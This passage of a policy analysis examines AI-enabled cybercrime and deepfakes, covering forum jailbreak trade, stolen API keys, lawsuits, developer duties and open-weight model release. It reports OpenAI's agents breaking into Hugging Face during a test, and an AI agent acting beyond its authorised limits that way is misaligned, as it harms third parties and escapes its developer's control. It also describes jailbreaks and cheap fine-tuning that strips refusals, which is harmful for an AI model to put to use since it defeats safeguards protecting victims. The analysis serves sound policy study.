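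The researchers were more likely to find successful uses of AI because an AI model chose about four in five of the threads they read closely, and its selection heavily over-represented discussions of coding. Even so, they found no significant evidence that beginners were learning to hack with AI or building working tools with it. Beginners complained that they could not get usable code, and experienced members mocked some of their attempts. People who could already program said AI saved them time, mostly on generic tasks and often in lawful jobs or hobbies.

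Hughes and colleagues think this is because coding skill was not the main obstacle. A beginner can already buy an attack service or download a ready-made script, which may work better than anything a chatbot would give them. New members also come to forums for company and status, which chatbots are poor at providing.

AI made more difference to high-volume, low-profit schemes. Forum members used it to run social media bots, talk to the targets of romance scams and fill websites with text that would attract advertising money. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of human work. Some scammers complained that AI had hurt their business, because lonely people were talking to chatbots instead and had become warier of strangers online.

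### Guardrails as friction

For a time, people on the forums advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly trained for crime and without guardrails. People claiming to have developed one eventually admitted that it was little more than an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Interest declined from early 2024, and discussion shifted to jailbreaks for mainstream models.

Those jailbreaks then became harder to find. After late 2024, forum members complained that a working method usually lasted only a few days to a week. Many reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had weaker guardrails than American models, and some turned to models they could run themselves, although these were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of AI companies, call this compelling evidence that guardrails add useful friction for beginners. They also note that forum members think the police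 could monitor their chatbot use, a small sign of deterrence by punishment.

Jailbreaks may also be scarce on public forums because people with reliable ones keep them private, since a provider may read the forum and block whatever is posted. More people may have done this as providers became faster at blocking jailbreaks. Skilled offenders may therefore still have jailbreaks that work, but the shortage could hinder beginners, who are the most likely to depend on what others share.

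The researchers suggest a cleverer measure, the price of getting around guardrails. If guardrails work, people who sell prohibited output should be able to charge more. A seller on one forum offered undressed pictures for $1 each in 2023, and ISD's 2026 study of undressing services found prices of up to $1 an image. On that rough comparison, the price has not risen. But many sellers can now use open-weight models, so the price may show how easy those are to obtain rather than how well hosted models refuse.

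An update extends the study to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members widely adopted Claude for coding, much as lawful software companies did. Beginners still complained that they needed more expertise to get useful results, and people who finished a project often could not make money from it. Jailbreaks were still in demand but had become more elaborate. Fake sellers of Claude access also became more common, so would-be offenders risked losing their money before they could use the model.

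The researchers still found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime, and their advice to governments is "don't panic". The update supports this conclusion less firmly than the original study did, because they read only 575 threads for it, nearly all from a sample that an AI model had selected.

### Intrusions with AI in 2026

Providers' own investigations show far more serious misuse. The table gives four of the operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

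| Operator | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking activist | Tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 |
| A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations |

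AI agents did much of the work in several of these operations. The activist used them to look for weaknesses in the websites of European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a site where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement. In some breaches, ShinyHunters stole data within a few hours of first gaining access.

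Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its evidence is strongest on speed and scale, because one person did work that would previously have needed a team. The evidence is weaker on whether complete beginners can now do the same, because at least one of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and the affiliates belonged to a group already known for large thefts. Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and unusual, so they do not show how often such attacks happen.

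Two police cases are better evidence about beginners. In a Japanese case of AI-assisted hacking, the suspect was 15, but teenagers were breaking into computers long before chatbots, so the case may be weak evidence about AI. A South Korean case is harder to reconcile with the forum study. Police there made seven arrests over the hacking of about 90 organisations, allegedly by a man with no IT training who used AI, although nobody can know what he would have managed with ready-made tools.

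### Why forums may miss professional groups

Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. Professional groups have reason to avoid them, since police, journalists and rivals read them too. Some ransomware gangs recruited by referral after the large forums banned their adverts in 2021. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes malware developers who posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups, the kind of channel that a study of general forums could easily miss.

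Successful offenders also have less reason to post than beginners who are stuck, because they gain nothing by telling competitors about a profitable method. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that real advances normally lead to a public trade in tools, guides and services, and they found hardly any such trade for hacking. The history of booters and ransomware supports their argument, since both became services that less skilled people could buy.

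That trade may take time to appear. Most of the forum threads studied date from before 2026, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download a framework that automates many steps of an attack, and that several of the operators it caught had used one. The two kinds of evidence are fairly consistent. Most people on open forums gained little from AI up to mid-2026, while a smaller number of capable or persistent offenders gained a lot. A few such offenders can do great harm even if the average forum member is no more dangerous than before.

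### Stolen accounts

Many of the most serious offenders used other people's accounts. Companies that build products on a hosted model use API keys, secret codes that let their software send requests and charge them to the company's account. Staff sometimes leave these keys in published code or apps, where criminals search for them. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

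Stolen API keys weaken almost all of a provider's controls. The provider bills the victim for the thief's use and logs it under the victim's account. Identity checks don't stop the thief because the real customer has already passed them. Banning the account cuts off an innocent company, and the thief switches to another stolen key. The provider can still refuse harmful requests and look for sudden changes in how an account is used, but it is less likely to learn who is responsible.

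Criminals also resell stolen access to AI models. Anthropic found one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' logins. Such cheating may deter some buyers, as fear of fake booter (DDoS-for-hire) sites was meant to do.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented legal action against this trade is a civil lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), which calls the group Storm-2139, some members wrote tools for misusing AI services, others adapted the tools and sold access, and buyers used them to make prohibited images, often sexual images of celebrities. The group got into the AI services with legitimate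 customers' login details, which it had found exposed online.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the alleged developers, who live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says the alleged scheme used stolen API keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. In the complaint, Microsoft alleged that one defendant also had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so if one company had blocked the group, it might just have switched to another.

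Microsoft could sue under existing laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, copyright law and a law against racketeering. As in the Cobalt Strike case, it could act before any conviction. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, and The Record reports that this helped the company investigate further.

The seizure alarmed members, who speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email said that a single service had more than 3,500 users, but may have exaggerated. Other people posted the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details online.

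Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent effect but has published no figures. Its evidence shows that some members were frightened or angry, not that fewer people bought or sold stolen access afterwards. Booter users also talked more about arrest after the 2022 seizures, but the number of attacks recovered within weeks. The mutual blame is more promising, because distrust did lasting damage to LockBit. But according to Anthropic, stolen access was still on sale in 2026, though Storm-2139 may have had little to do with it by then.

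An American judgment also affects the defendant in Iran much less than the one in Britain. In February 2025 Microsoft was still preparing to refer the case to the police in several countries, so any arrest was several steps away.

### The Biden voice-clone calls

Voice cloning led to an early test of how existing law handles deception with AI. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Biden's, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, admitted arranging the calls. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs, which hosts a voice generator, suspended the account behind the recording after the calls had gone out.

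State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one. Kramer told the jury that he had wanted to warn people about AI. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), he argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not approved the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. He also said that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary. The jury acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025.

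Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them. But neither argument depended on the voice being artificial, so a human impressionist who read the same script could have used the same defence.

The civil penalties have had little visible effect on Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, fined him $6 million. In November 2025, after he failed to defend a case brought by three voters, a federal judge ordered him to pay each of them $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay either the fine or the $22,500 owed to the voters.

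Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Lingo needs the regulator's goodwill to stay in business, so it had more reason to settle than the consultant, who thought the cases against him were a publicity stunt. Its payment may prevent more such calls than the consultant's larger fine if it makes phone companies check their customers more carefully. Nobody seems to have counted cloned-voice calls before and after these cases, so the cases' deterrent effect is unknown.

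### What an AI-specific offence would add

For most hacking and fraud, an AI-specific offence would add little, because the conduct is already a serious crime and a longer sentence would probably deter few people. It could also make cases harder to prosecute, since prosecutors would have to prove that the offender had used AI. A hosted provider's logs might help them prove this, but not if the offender had used someone else's account.

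A new offence is more useful where an existing one leaves a gap. New Hampshire could define impersonation to include any recognisable copy of a person's voice, whether or not the message gives a name or the person is a declared candidate. Many states have passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. These laws must leave room for satire and political speech, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down one of California's for restricting too much speech.

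Sometimes regulators can clarify an existing law instead of waiting for a legislature to pass a new one. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the Biden calls, the FCC ruled that a law on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI-generated ones, making clear to callers that the practice was illegal. The ruling may have deterred some businesses that wanted to stay within the law, but callers who already hid behind false numbers had less reason to care.

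The largest gap concerns attacks that no human intended. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But prosecutors would still have to prove intent. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed think the Federal Trade Commission could treat such hacks as an unfair business practice, while others favour civil lawsuits or new laws. Any of these would put pressure on the developer but would not directly affect a customer who deliberately uses AI to commit a crime.

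### Duties on developers

Governments have started to require developers to manage the risks of their models. A company that expects a penalty for weak safeguards may spend more on refusals, monitoring and bans, which should make it harder for customers to use its models for crime. Grok is the clearest case of a provider adding safeguards under pressure, although the pressure came from publicity and blocks as well as the law.

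California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the break-ins that Anthropic described would probably fall well below those thresholds.

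The EU AI Act goes somewhat further for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which includes help with cyberattacks among those risks. Those that break the rules can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act therefore gives providers a reason to test whether their models help hackers, but leaves them much freedom over how to respond.

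The US Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models cause third parties harm that nobody intended. That would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face more clearly than a scam run by a customer.

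California is already testing whether existing law covers such an incident. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state won, other developers would have a reason to take more care with their agents. The win would be a less direct precedent for crimes by customers, because these agents were carrying out OpenAI's own test.

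There is no good evidence yet that any of these duties has reduced misuse by customers. Anthropic's bans rose steeply in the months when SB 53 came into force, but the law does not require companies to ban anyone, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were already banning offenders and publishing reports about them before it took effect. Providers also have commercial reasons to take some of the same measures, since they lose money and customers when criminals steal API keys.

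Any effect of the law on misuse would be hard to measure, even with better data. The big providers offer much the same models worldwide, so there is no obvious group of unaffected users for comparison. Researchers could compare developers just large enough to fall under most of SB 53's duties with slightly smaller ones, before and after January 2026. But better monitoring would increase the amount of recorded misuse, as it does with reports of abuse images. California's incident reports will not solve this problem, because developers do not have to report every ordinary hack or fraud committed by a customer.

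## Open-weight models and the limits of prohibition

No provider can refuse or ban people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, so the developer has to act before release, and everyone else has to target the people and websites that use or distribute the model. Two such attempts produced useful figures. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot weakened a model's hacking skills before publishing it. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people.

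### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that hosts a model can still add a filter or close an account after release, but a developer that has published the weights can only offer a safer version and hope that people switch. Anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep the original weights, much as botnet operators kept copies of Mirai's source code.

Refusals are especially easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests.

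Some open-weight models can be misused without fine-tuning. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they have a commercial interest in that comparison.

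Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and these companies can keep logs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. Fireworks could monitor its customers and ban them, as OpenAI does. But a banned customer can go to another host with the same model, or rent computers and run it privately. Control therefore depends on many companies acting together instead of on a single provider.

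### What still gets in the way

The law against the harmful act still applies when someone uses an open-weight model, and Britain's new offence will also cover possessing a model adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. But police have to find the offender without a provider's records.

Hardware is a serious obstacle to running the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Just holding them in memory would require 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A teenager with a gaming computer cannot run a model this large, but a criminal group can rent the chips by the hour.

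Renting the computing power for an attack can also cost little compared with the damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. It succeeded against six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That cost might deter a student acting out of boredom, but not an extortionist who expects a ransom of $400,000.

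Image models are much smaller, so hardware hardly limits the people who make sexual deepfakes. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found that someone could adapt an image model to depict a particular person with about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful home graphics card.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 that received much more of the final stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned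 to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the difference with its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives results for K3 and a rival open-weight model.

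| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal worked in that the released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot had raised the success rate from 33.3% to 90.5% in just over three months. At that average pace, 9.5 points is a little over two weeks of progress.

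An attacker may also be able to make up the difference by trying more often. The 90.5% score allowed three attempts at each task. If the released model was also allowed three attempts and every task was equally hard, its score would imply about a 42% chance of success per attempt, and five attempts would raise the score to about 94%. Some tasks may be beyond the model however often it tries, in which case extra attempts would help less. Still, someone with a private copy can rerun it as often as they can afford, and no provider sees the failed attempts.

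Moonshot's restraint did little to limit what was available, because anyone who wanted a stronger hacking model could use DeepSeek's. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from pushing the limits of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. A rule of staying behind hosted models sets no fixed limit on hacking ability, so if the best hosted models keep improving, a developer can follow the rule and still publish a more dangerous model every few months.

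The experiment is still valuable because few developers publish results both with and without such a removal. It also suggests that developers can show restraint without ruining a product, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a demanding coding test.

### Whether the removal lasts

An offender could try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the model on hacking material. Moonshot does not seem to have published a test of this, and studies of other models differ on how hard it would be.

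In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data before training language models from scratch. The models withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards could, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning reversed the filtering at relatively low cost in models trained on biological sequences.

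Moonshot's filtering may be easier to reverse than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot removed material only from later stages of training. By then, the model had presumably learned much about security from ordinary text. Outsiders cannot check what Moonshot left out, because it published only the weights. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code.

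*DETER* (2026) explains that filtering training documents more aggressively removes more useful knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge, because the same documents teach both. This is a particular problem in computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *DETER* proposes interrupting training at regular intervals to suppress the unwanted subject directly, which is meant to make the skill harder to restore later.

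*Position* (2026) raises the political objection that the same techniques could remove historical events or unwelcome opinions from a model. This is a good reason to ask developers to disclose what they filter, but a weak reason not to filter attack instructions, because a government that wants to censor a model can already do so.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Much of the supply of sexual deepfakes depends on small add-on files called LoRAs, which adapt a general image model to a subject or style. A LoRA of a particular woman lets anyone who downloads it generate new pictures of her.

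Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women, including some women with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many descriptions, but not all, signalled that the model was for sexual images, so the total may include models that were not made for abuse.

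Civitai's ban in May 2025 covered both images and models of real people, whether or not they were sexual. It removed the easiest place to find these models, a site with a search box, previews and download counts. But each model had already been downloaded more than 400 times on average, and the ban had no effect on copies on people's computers. Some users also saved models before Civitai removed them. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had come from Civitai.

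Medeiros and colleagues found that users of a 4chan deepfake community turned to file-sharing sites and torrents, which pass files between users' computers without a central host. Members reposted guides in each new thread that directed users to torrents of 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, and none of men. One user said that a respected model maker shared his work only by torrent because he was American. If so, the law changed how he distributed his models but did not stop him.

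Mentions of models, guides and file-sharing services on the 4chan board rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed this activity onto 4chan. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no earlier figures for comparison. The rise also came roughly two months after the ban, so other events could have caused it.

The same posts contain signs that the ban made models harder to get. One user wrote in July that since the ban "we had to make private new ones", and that they could not find models of two other celebrities. The 156 LoRAs in the guides are less than 1% of the number that Hawkins and his co-authors counted, although other collections surely exist. Many of the guides had gone offline by the end of the study. Only 62 of the 17,702 posts requesting an image received one in a direct reply, so newcomers could not rely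 on experts to make images for them.

The ban probably hindered casual users more than committed ones. Someone who knows how to train a LoRA can replace a missing model in minutes, while someone who only knows how to download one has to find a torrent, learn to make a model or pay an undressing service. Nobody has measured how many people gave up instead.

### How far open-weight models trail

A hosted provider can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals only until an open-weight model has it too. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding the date when a hosted model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

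Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking. The Decoder gives an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had put the gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025.

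| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Overall performance | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The latest gap, 93 days, is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag for hacking seems to be longer, perhaps because developers such as Moonshot hold back some of that ability or because hacking tests reward different skills. All these estimates depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed.

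The estimates also count from the date a hosted model becomes public. A laboratory may have had the ability privately for months before that, so defenders who get early access can have a longer head start than the table shows.

Anthropic tried to use such a head start in 2026. The company judged that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks on its own, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic's announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that an open-weight model with similar skills had arrived.

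How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it to fix flaws. Suppose they fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. They would fix about 27% of the original flaws in three months and about 52% in seven. The extra four months almost double the number fixed, but nearly half the flaws remain when the model becomes available to everyone. For a harm that defenders cannot patch, such as a convincing fake photograph, a delay only postpones the problem.

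Access controls can still work indefinitely for the most advanced models, because a provider can restrict each new model in turn, but control over any particular ability is temporary. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same limit, since other people could soon build a model of the same size.

### The case for restricting release

The danger of an open-weight model depends on what it adds to the tools criminals already have. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and called the added danger "marginal risk". If an offender can already buy a working attack for $20, a model that writes a similar one adds little. The paper found that most earlier research had not compared the models with existing tools.

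The added risk is clearest for sexual images. Photo editing has existed for decades, but it took skill, while a LoRA lets a beginner produce hundreds of pictures of the same person. Ding and colleagues see the same pattern beginning with open-weight video generators. A model built to make sexual images of a private individual has almost no defensive or scientific value, so banning it would have little effect on honest users.

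The evidence on hacking is more evenly balanced. The Firefox experiment is strong evidence of added risk, because the model turned security fixes into attacks without an expert's help, and no provider could cut off access to it. But people with stolen accounts have done comparable harm with hosted models. Forum members who ran their own models mostly found them slower and less capable, though that was before the releases of mid-2026.

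Defenders also gain from open release. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Moonshot argues that open models help teams that maintain old code, which rarely gets a security review. Such teams might not qualify for a restricted programme like Anthropic's.

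The benefits reach attackers before they reach defenders. Attackers can use a flaw the day they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get millions of people to install it. The Firefox attacks exploited that interval. This supports a delay of some months for models with unusually strong hacking skills, but not a permanent ban, since defenders will still need the same tools.

### The case for openness

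Open models serve people whom commercial providers have little reason to help. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Independent researchers can also test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, as Ament and colleagues did.

A larger argument is that if only a few companies have the strongest models, they decide who may use them and for what. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and a bank or hospital outside the programme had no right of appeal. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* is sceptical of leading laboratories that portray open models as dangerous and their own as safe. Those laboratories profit when customers believe them. Hosted models have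 also caused serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

Open weights spread the use of AI more than its development. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's computing power for AI has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A university that downloads Kimi can use it without permission, but still depends on Moonshot to build the next model. Moonshot also keeps some commercial control through Kimi K3's licence. According to TechInformed, companies that sell access to the model may need a separate agreement, but private users do not.

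The strongest practical objection to a national ban is that developers in other countries can keep releasing weights. By Raschka's figures, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had banned its own companies from releasing weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been the best open-weight model in the world.

A ban on using foreign models would affect businesses more than criminals. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own model, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work. Both companies would have to stop using Kimi under a ban, but a ransomware affiliate in Russia would not.

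American controls on advanced chips are an indirect way to slow foreign developers. They may have raised Moonshot's costs, but its president said scarce computing power forced the company to focus on efficiency. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned chips. The controls may still have widened the gap between American and Chinese laboratories, because nobody knows what the Chinese ones would have built without them.

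On balance, the evidence supports restricting particular dangerous abilities and models made for abuse, rather than banning the publication of weights in general. No agreement exists among the few countries with leading laboratories, but one could do more, since very few organisations can train leading models.

### How current law treats open release

No major jurisdiction seems to ban the publication of a general-purpose model's weights. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open models for new dangers instead of restricting them. The US government came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when it required licences to export those of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, and in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban again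 in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, so their developers have the same duties on systemic risks whether or not they publish the weights. A developer can still publish after meeting those duties, but it is hard to see how the EU would make it reduce a risk discovered a year later, when thousands of people have the weights.

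Existing laws on criminal tools could in principle apply to open-weight models. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used to commit an offence, and a developer that knows its model is good at hacking might believe this. But prosecutors also consider lawful uses, and millions of people use such models for ordinary coding. No model developer seems to have been prosecuted under such a law.

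The law is stricter about models with a harmful purpose, at least in Britain. A person who trains a LoRA to produce sexual images of a real woman could be prosecuted under the offence for intimate image generators before anyone uses the LoRA.

### Export controls on encryption

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. Until the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, and the government feared that foreign states and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence.

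In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters had meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, because books could legally be exported. Volunteers abroad later scanned the printed code of a newer version into a computer.

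Foreign programmers also wrote their own software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. That year a federal appeals court ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before the court could do so.

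The controls did affect ordinary users. Netscape, whose browser was then one of the most popular, sold a version abroad with deliberately weak encryption, and in 1995 a French student broke one of its encrypted messages in eight days. In 2015, long after the policy had ended, researchers found that more than a third of secure websites with trusted certificates still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which let attackers force some browsers to use it.

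Determined people therefore got strong encryption, while law-abiding companies supplied a weaker product to everyone else. A ban on open weights could have a similar effect if honest developers removed security knowledge that defenders needed from their models, while criminals used a foreign one. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects its user, while a hacking model can directly harm others.

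### DVD-copying code

The film industry started with a better legal position when it tried to suppress DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A 1998 American law prohibited distributing such tools. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped publish the program in 1999. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and a court ordered it to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to copies. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, accepting that computer code is speech but holding that the government could still regulate what the code does.

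The ruling suggests that a law against publishing dangerous weights could survive a free-speech challenge. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech.

The order did not remove DeCSS from the internet. Opponents put the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem to mock the ban. In 2004 a California court refused to protect the underlying method as a trade secret, partly because so many people already had it. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice.

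Prohibition had more success against businesses. The company 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software in shops until courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed that year. In 2009 another court blocked a similar product from RealNetworks. People could still find free programs for copying films, but no large company could offer one. Civitai's ban had much the same effect on models of real people. Hosting sites are also more important for a model like Kimi than they were for DeCSS, because the model's weights are far too large to print on a T-shirt.

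### Lawsuits over music file-sharing

The music industry's campaign is the best measured of the three. A court order shut down Napster, the first popular service for swapping songs, in July 2001, and its users moved to others such as Kazaa. In September 2003 the American record industry began suing individual users, and it had sued about 35,000 by the time it stopped in 2008.

The early lawsuits seemed to work at first. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. By February 2004 it had risen to 18%. Some people may have kept downloading and stopped admitting it. Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) avoided that problem by tracking more than 2,000 file-sharers directly. They found that people shared fewer songs after the legal threats, but plenty of music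 remained available on the networks.

In April 2009, a new Swedish law made it easier for copyright owners to identify file-sharers. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such change. Over the first six months, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because few people faced action under the law.

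The Swedish result shows that a new law can deter people who download files at home, out of sight of the police. It also suggests that they soon learn how likely they are to be caught, and that a law against using or sharing open-weight models would need regular, visible enforcement to keep deterring people.

Streaming later drew many people away from piracy. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify reduced piracy by offering a convenient lawful alternative. The same approach can work for some uses of open-weight models, since a cheap hosted model can satisfy people who only want help with coding, but someone who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate has no lawful service to switch to.
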